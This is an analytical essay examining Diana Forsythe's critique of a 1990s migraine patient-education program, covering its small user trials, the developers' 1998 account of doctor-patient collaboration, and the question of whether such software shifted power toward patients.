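In "New Bottles, Old Wine", Forsythe moved from the program's content to its possible effects. She argued that a system meant to empower patients "may actually reinforce" the advantage that doctors already had over them. She said "may", and she had no measurements of the program's effects, but "reinforce" is still a strong word because it means that doctors would end up in a stronger position than before. If patients read their sheets and went on seeing the doctor exactly as before, the program would have failed to empower them without adding to the doctors' advantage.

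A patient has power in a consultation if she can affect what happens to her. She might get the doctor to treat her milder headaches as well as the severe ones, or refuse a drug without losing the doctor's care. Being informed can help with this, but a woman may understand how nortriptyline prevents headaches and still have no say in whether she takes it. She may also be satisfied without having power, because many people are content to let a doctor decide. A patient who uses her power may even comply less. If she stops taking the drug because she finds the drowsiness worse than the headaches, researchers measuring compliance would count her as a failure, although she has made a decision about her own treatment.

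The program could strengthen doctors even though it gave patients information. It could repeat and justify a prescription as often as a patient liked, but it could never change one. A patient who took her doubts to the computer got an explanation, when raising them with her doctor might have got her a different drug. A doctor who knew that the computer would do the explaining might also explain less, which would leave her less time to object. On the other hand, she went home with a printout, and she could write questions on it and bring it to her next appointment. Finding out which of these happened required watching people use the program and then see their doctors.

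### What the trials could show

Buchanan and colleagues tried the program on 16 people. Three women who had answered an advertisement came in 45 minutes before an appointment with a neurologist and filled out the computer questionnaire while an interviewer sat beside them. After the neurologist examined them, they used the explanation program in the next room. Another 13 people, who had responded to an open call, did the same without seeing the neurologist. The account of the trials doesn't include the diagnosis the program used for these 13, although the program needed one to write an information sheet.

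The questionnaire took 33 minutes on average. Ten of the 16 people said it asked for more information than their doctors had, and six could think of something their doctor should know that it hadn't asked about. All 16 would use it again if their doctor asked them to, and 13 would recommend it to a friend.

The interviewer then asked about the explanation program:

| Question | "Yes", out of 16 |
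|---|---|
| Did you like using it? | 16 |
| Was it worth the trouble? | 16 |
| Did it tell you anything new? | 15 |
| Was the information useful to you? | 15 |
| Did all of it make sense? | 13 |
| Did you learn anything you would not have asked your doctor? | 12 |
| Will it help you manage your headaches better? | 9 |
| Did anything seem confusing or inappropriate? | 8 |

People clearly enjoyed the program. One of the women who saw the neurologist said the information had "changed my life", and another participant read for three hours and would have gone on. But they were volunteers, and there was no comparison group that spent the same time with a leaflet or a nurse. The interviewer who asked for their opinion had also just been sitting next to them, which would make most people reluctant to criticize the program.

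The team's summary was also a little more positive than the answers. The team reported that everyone had learned something from the explanation program, though one person had said no. It attributed the complaints about confusing or inappropriate material mostly to wording. That may be right, but the question asked about two different faults at once. Better wording can fix a confusing term like "prophylactic", but reassurance that is inappropriate because it doesn't address what the patient is afraid of may need different content.

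Fifteen people found the information useful, but only nine expected it to help them manage their headaches. The team left this difference for further research. Forsythe's argument suggests one explanation, that textbook facts can be interesting without helping people much in living with migraine. But the difference could easily come from the gaps in the program's drug information, or from people's realistic view of how much any information can help with a bad migraine.

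The interviewer asked nothing about power, such as whether people felt readier to query a diagnosis or ask for a different treatment. The closest evidence comes from the 12 people who learned something they would not have asked a doctor. Getting an answer without having to raise the subject in a consultation was a real gain, but they may still not have raised it with a doctor.

Different questions would not have helped much, because patients used the explanation program only after seeing the neurologist. The trials included only three consultations, all in this order. The neurologist did not look at the computer's summary until the examination was over, so that the team could compare the two histories.

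A fair test of Forsythe's claim would have followed patients who used the program to their next appointment and compared them with patients who had read only a leaflet. It could have started by counting the questions patients asked, as West did in a study the team cited, which found that patients ask few. An observer would also have needed to record whether anything the patient said changed the plan, since a patient can ask many questions and still leave with the prescription the doctor already intended to write.

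Buchanan and colleagues called the trials a study of patients' perceptions and wrote that they had "yet to demonstrate" better outcomes. Better outcomes would not have settled whether the program shifted power towards patients, since a patient may have fewer headaches precisely because she does as she is told.

### The developers' idea of collaboration

Buchanan and colleagues gave the fullest statement of the developers' side in a 1998 paper, which Forsythe did not co-write. They presented the program as a mediator between doctor and patient, who know very different things about medicine and use the program at different times. They wanted patient care to become a partnership, and they too spoke of empowering patients. In their view, patients who had enough information and understood it could manage more of their own treatment, and might even adjust a dose within a range set by the doctor.

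Someone with migraine manages the condition mostly at home, so being able to change a dose without waiting for an appointment would give her some real control. But the doctor still sets the limits, and the paper doesn't describe how she might get them changed. Being responsible for carrying out a plan gives her much less power than having a say in it would.

In the 1998 framework, patients could answer questions in the order they preferred, add their own concerns to the doctor's summary, and decide what to read and for how long. Doctors could edit the questions, the possible answers and the explanatory text. Buchanan and colleagues wrote that neither the patient nor the system was ever in exclusive control, and that the system let patients explore "while trying to best achieve the physician's goals". Those goals were collecting and presenting the information needed for diagnosis and treatment,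 which most patients would also want. Buchanan and colleagues also wrote that the program should deal with both doctors and patients in terms of their own goals, but the paper is much vaguer about what happens when those goals differ.

The program also kept a time-stamped record of everything the patient did, and told her so at the start. The developers thought the time she spent on a topic could show her doctor what was worrying her. This might well help a patient who was afraid of a tumour and couldn't bring herself to mention it. But it would also let the doctor see what she had read in private, while she had no similar view of the doctor's reasoning.

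The developers listed "lack of patient initiative" among the obstacles to good communication, citing research showing that doctors ask the questions and patients answer them. One of the studies, by Richard Frankel, found that medical consultations tend to discourage patients from asking questions. By calling this a lack of initiative, the developers treated a feature of the consultation as a shortcoming of the patient.

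Buchanan and colleagues come closest to answering Forsythe when they discuss disagreement between the program and the physician. They write that the program must not contradict the physician, because this would undermine patients' confidence in the diagnosis and treatment. It therefore presented the physician's point of view first and let patients click through to alternatives, including symptoms that might suggest something other than migraine. The developers thus openly adopted and defended the point of view that Forsythe had found hidden in the design, so it was no longer a tacit assumption.

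There is also a decent reason for the rule, since a patient who gets one account from her doctor and another from a machine may end up trusting neither. But the rule also protects a doctor who is mistaken, and a patient with the wrong diagnosis would have to click on the right phrase to find grounds for doubt. The developers acknowledged that they had not yet dealt with how complete the information was.

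The paper does not reply to Forsythe by name or cite "New Bottles, Old Wine". The only work of hers it cites is the 1995 paper she wrote with the team. The journal received the manuscript on the last day of 1996, the year her article came out, and the authors revised it the following July, so they had time to add a reference. They may not have read the article. In a footnote, they explained the ethnography, described finding out what patients and doctors want to know as a prerequisite for building such tools, and said that the paper had not emphasised it.

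The team offered new evidence that the program helped. After learning that several users had asked about tumours, a clinician on the team began to raise the subject with later patients. This is the best evidence against Forsythe in any of the team's papers, because patients' worries changed what a doctor did. However, it involves only one clinician, who was also a member of the team.

Their other example is weaker. They wrote that patients became better at discussing treatment with their physicians, including what drugs like Inderal mean for people who exercise hard. They based their observations on 16 patients in "a realistic setting". These are apparently the 16 from the earlier trials, of whom 13 never saw the neurologist and three read their explanations only after the visit. Any improved discussion must have happened later, and the paper describes none.

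One woman's story shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. She had severe migraines, had sought help several times without success, and was trying to live with them on her own. After reading much of the program's material, she decided that treatment might help after all and made another appointment with the neurologist. She may have gained a treatment she had wrongly given up on. The clinic also regained a patient, which the developers wanted. They described partnership as "one strategy for physicians to motivate patients to persist". Whether she gained any power depends on what happened when she went back.

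### Forsythe as co-author and critic

Forsythe's name is on both the favourable 1995 paper and the criticism. The two accounts are mostly compatible, because users can like a program, and fieldwork can correct several of its designers' assumptions, while its text still presents migraine as a neurologist sees it. The 1995 paper claimed only to have addressed many of patients' concerns, not all of them.

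One of its conclusions is harder to reconcile with her article. The team wrote tentatively that the information and its format "do not need major revision". If a whole kind of knowledge was missing, the program did need a major revision. Forsythe may have changed her mind after the team revised the paper in October 1994. Or, with five co-authors, she may have accepted a sentence she would not have written herself. The papers don't show which explanation is right.

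Forsythe probably knew the favourable evidence well. The acknowledgements in the 1998 paper by Buchanan and colleagues credit her with running the patient surveys as well as the ethnography. If those surveys included the interviews after the trials, she gathered much of the praise for the program herself.

Forsythe's place on the team let her hear designers talk about users while they were still making decisions, and tell them when they were wrong. But she relied on them for access, her part in a shared grant and joint publications. Forsythe discussed this as part of a wider change in anthropology in "Ethics and Politics of Studying Up in Technoscience", a chapter of her posthumous collection. Anthropologists had traditionally held more power than the people they studied, but those who study scientists often have less power than the scientists and depend on them.

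Such dependence might have made her go easy on colleagues, or left her with frustrations that later came out in her account, and it's hard to know which. By November 1996 she had moved to the University of California, San Francisco, so she no longer worked alongside the people in the article when it appeared.

A more ordinary limitation is that Forsythe studied the designers alone. Brostoff and Bee helped with the research on patients, but the published papers mention nobody else who studied the designers, and nobody has published a second analysis of her notes on them. This matters particularly for an argument about omissions, because deciding that something important went unsaid in a meeting takes more judgement than checking what a designer said. Van Voorst and Ahlin, writing about ethnographies of artificial intelligence, treat attention to subtle or absent evidence as a crucial part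 of the method, along with committed fieldwork and trusting relationships. Forsythe had the access to do this, but others must take much of her account on trust.

The collection includes a response by James Fleck that challenges Forsythe's earlier work on how artificial intelligence researchers construct knowledge, followed by her reply. The migraine chapter has no such response, which is a pity, because Buchanan or Moore could have said where they thought she had misread them.

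### What later readers took up

In *It's Just a Matter of Common Sense*, published two years after her death, Forsythe (1999) argued more generally that ethnography in software design looks simple from outside, so people without training leave out parts of the work that anthropologists consider important. She described six misconceptions she had met among scientists and called work based on them superficial and unreliable. The essay drew on her decade in software design, including her time in Pittsburgh.

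The developers' 1998 footnote is a mild example of the problem. A reader would learn from it that ethnographers had found out what patients wanted to know, but not that one of them had also studied the designers' assumptions, or that her work had changed what the team set out to build.

One digital library lists 128 works that cite this essay, including a 2025 study by Hubert Zając and colleagues that examined radiologists' work and the support they might want from artificial intelligence. These citations show the reach of Forsythe's ideas about method, but they are not evidence either way about the migraine program.

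According to a summary on AcaWiki, a website for summaries of academic work, the migraine article is the chapter of Forsythe's collection most likely to interest sociologists. The summary praises the article for studying empirically how values enter technology before turning to what medical informatics should do. That praise is fair, but the summary adds no evidence for Forsythe's claim about power, which she inferred from the program's design.

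Buchanan and colleagues reported that they had reused the questionnaire program, with new medical knowledge, for prototypes in two other areas of medicine. The text planner later produced software documentation and presentations about statistical databases. The researchers still did not know whether the method for generating follow-up questions would cover what users in other fields wanted to ask, and they mentioned no new fieldwork to find out.
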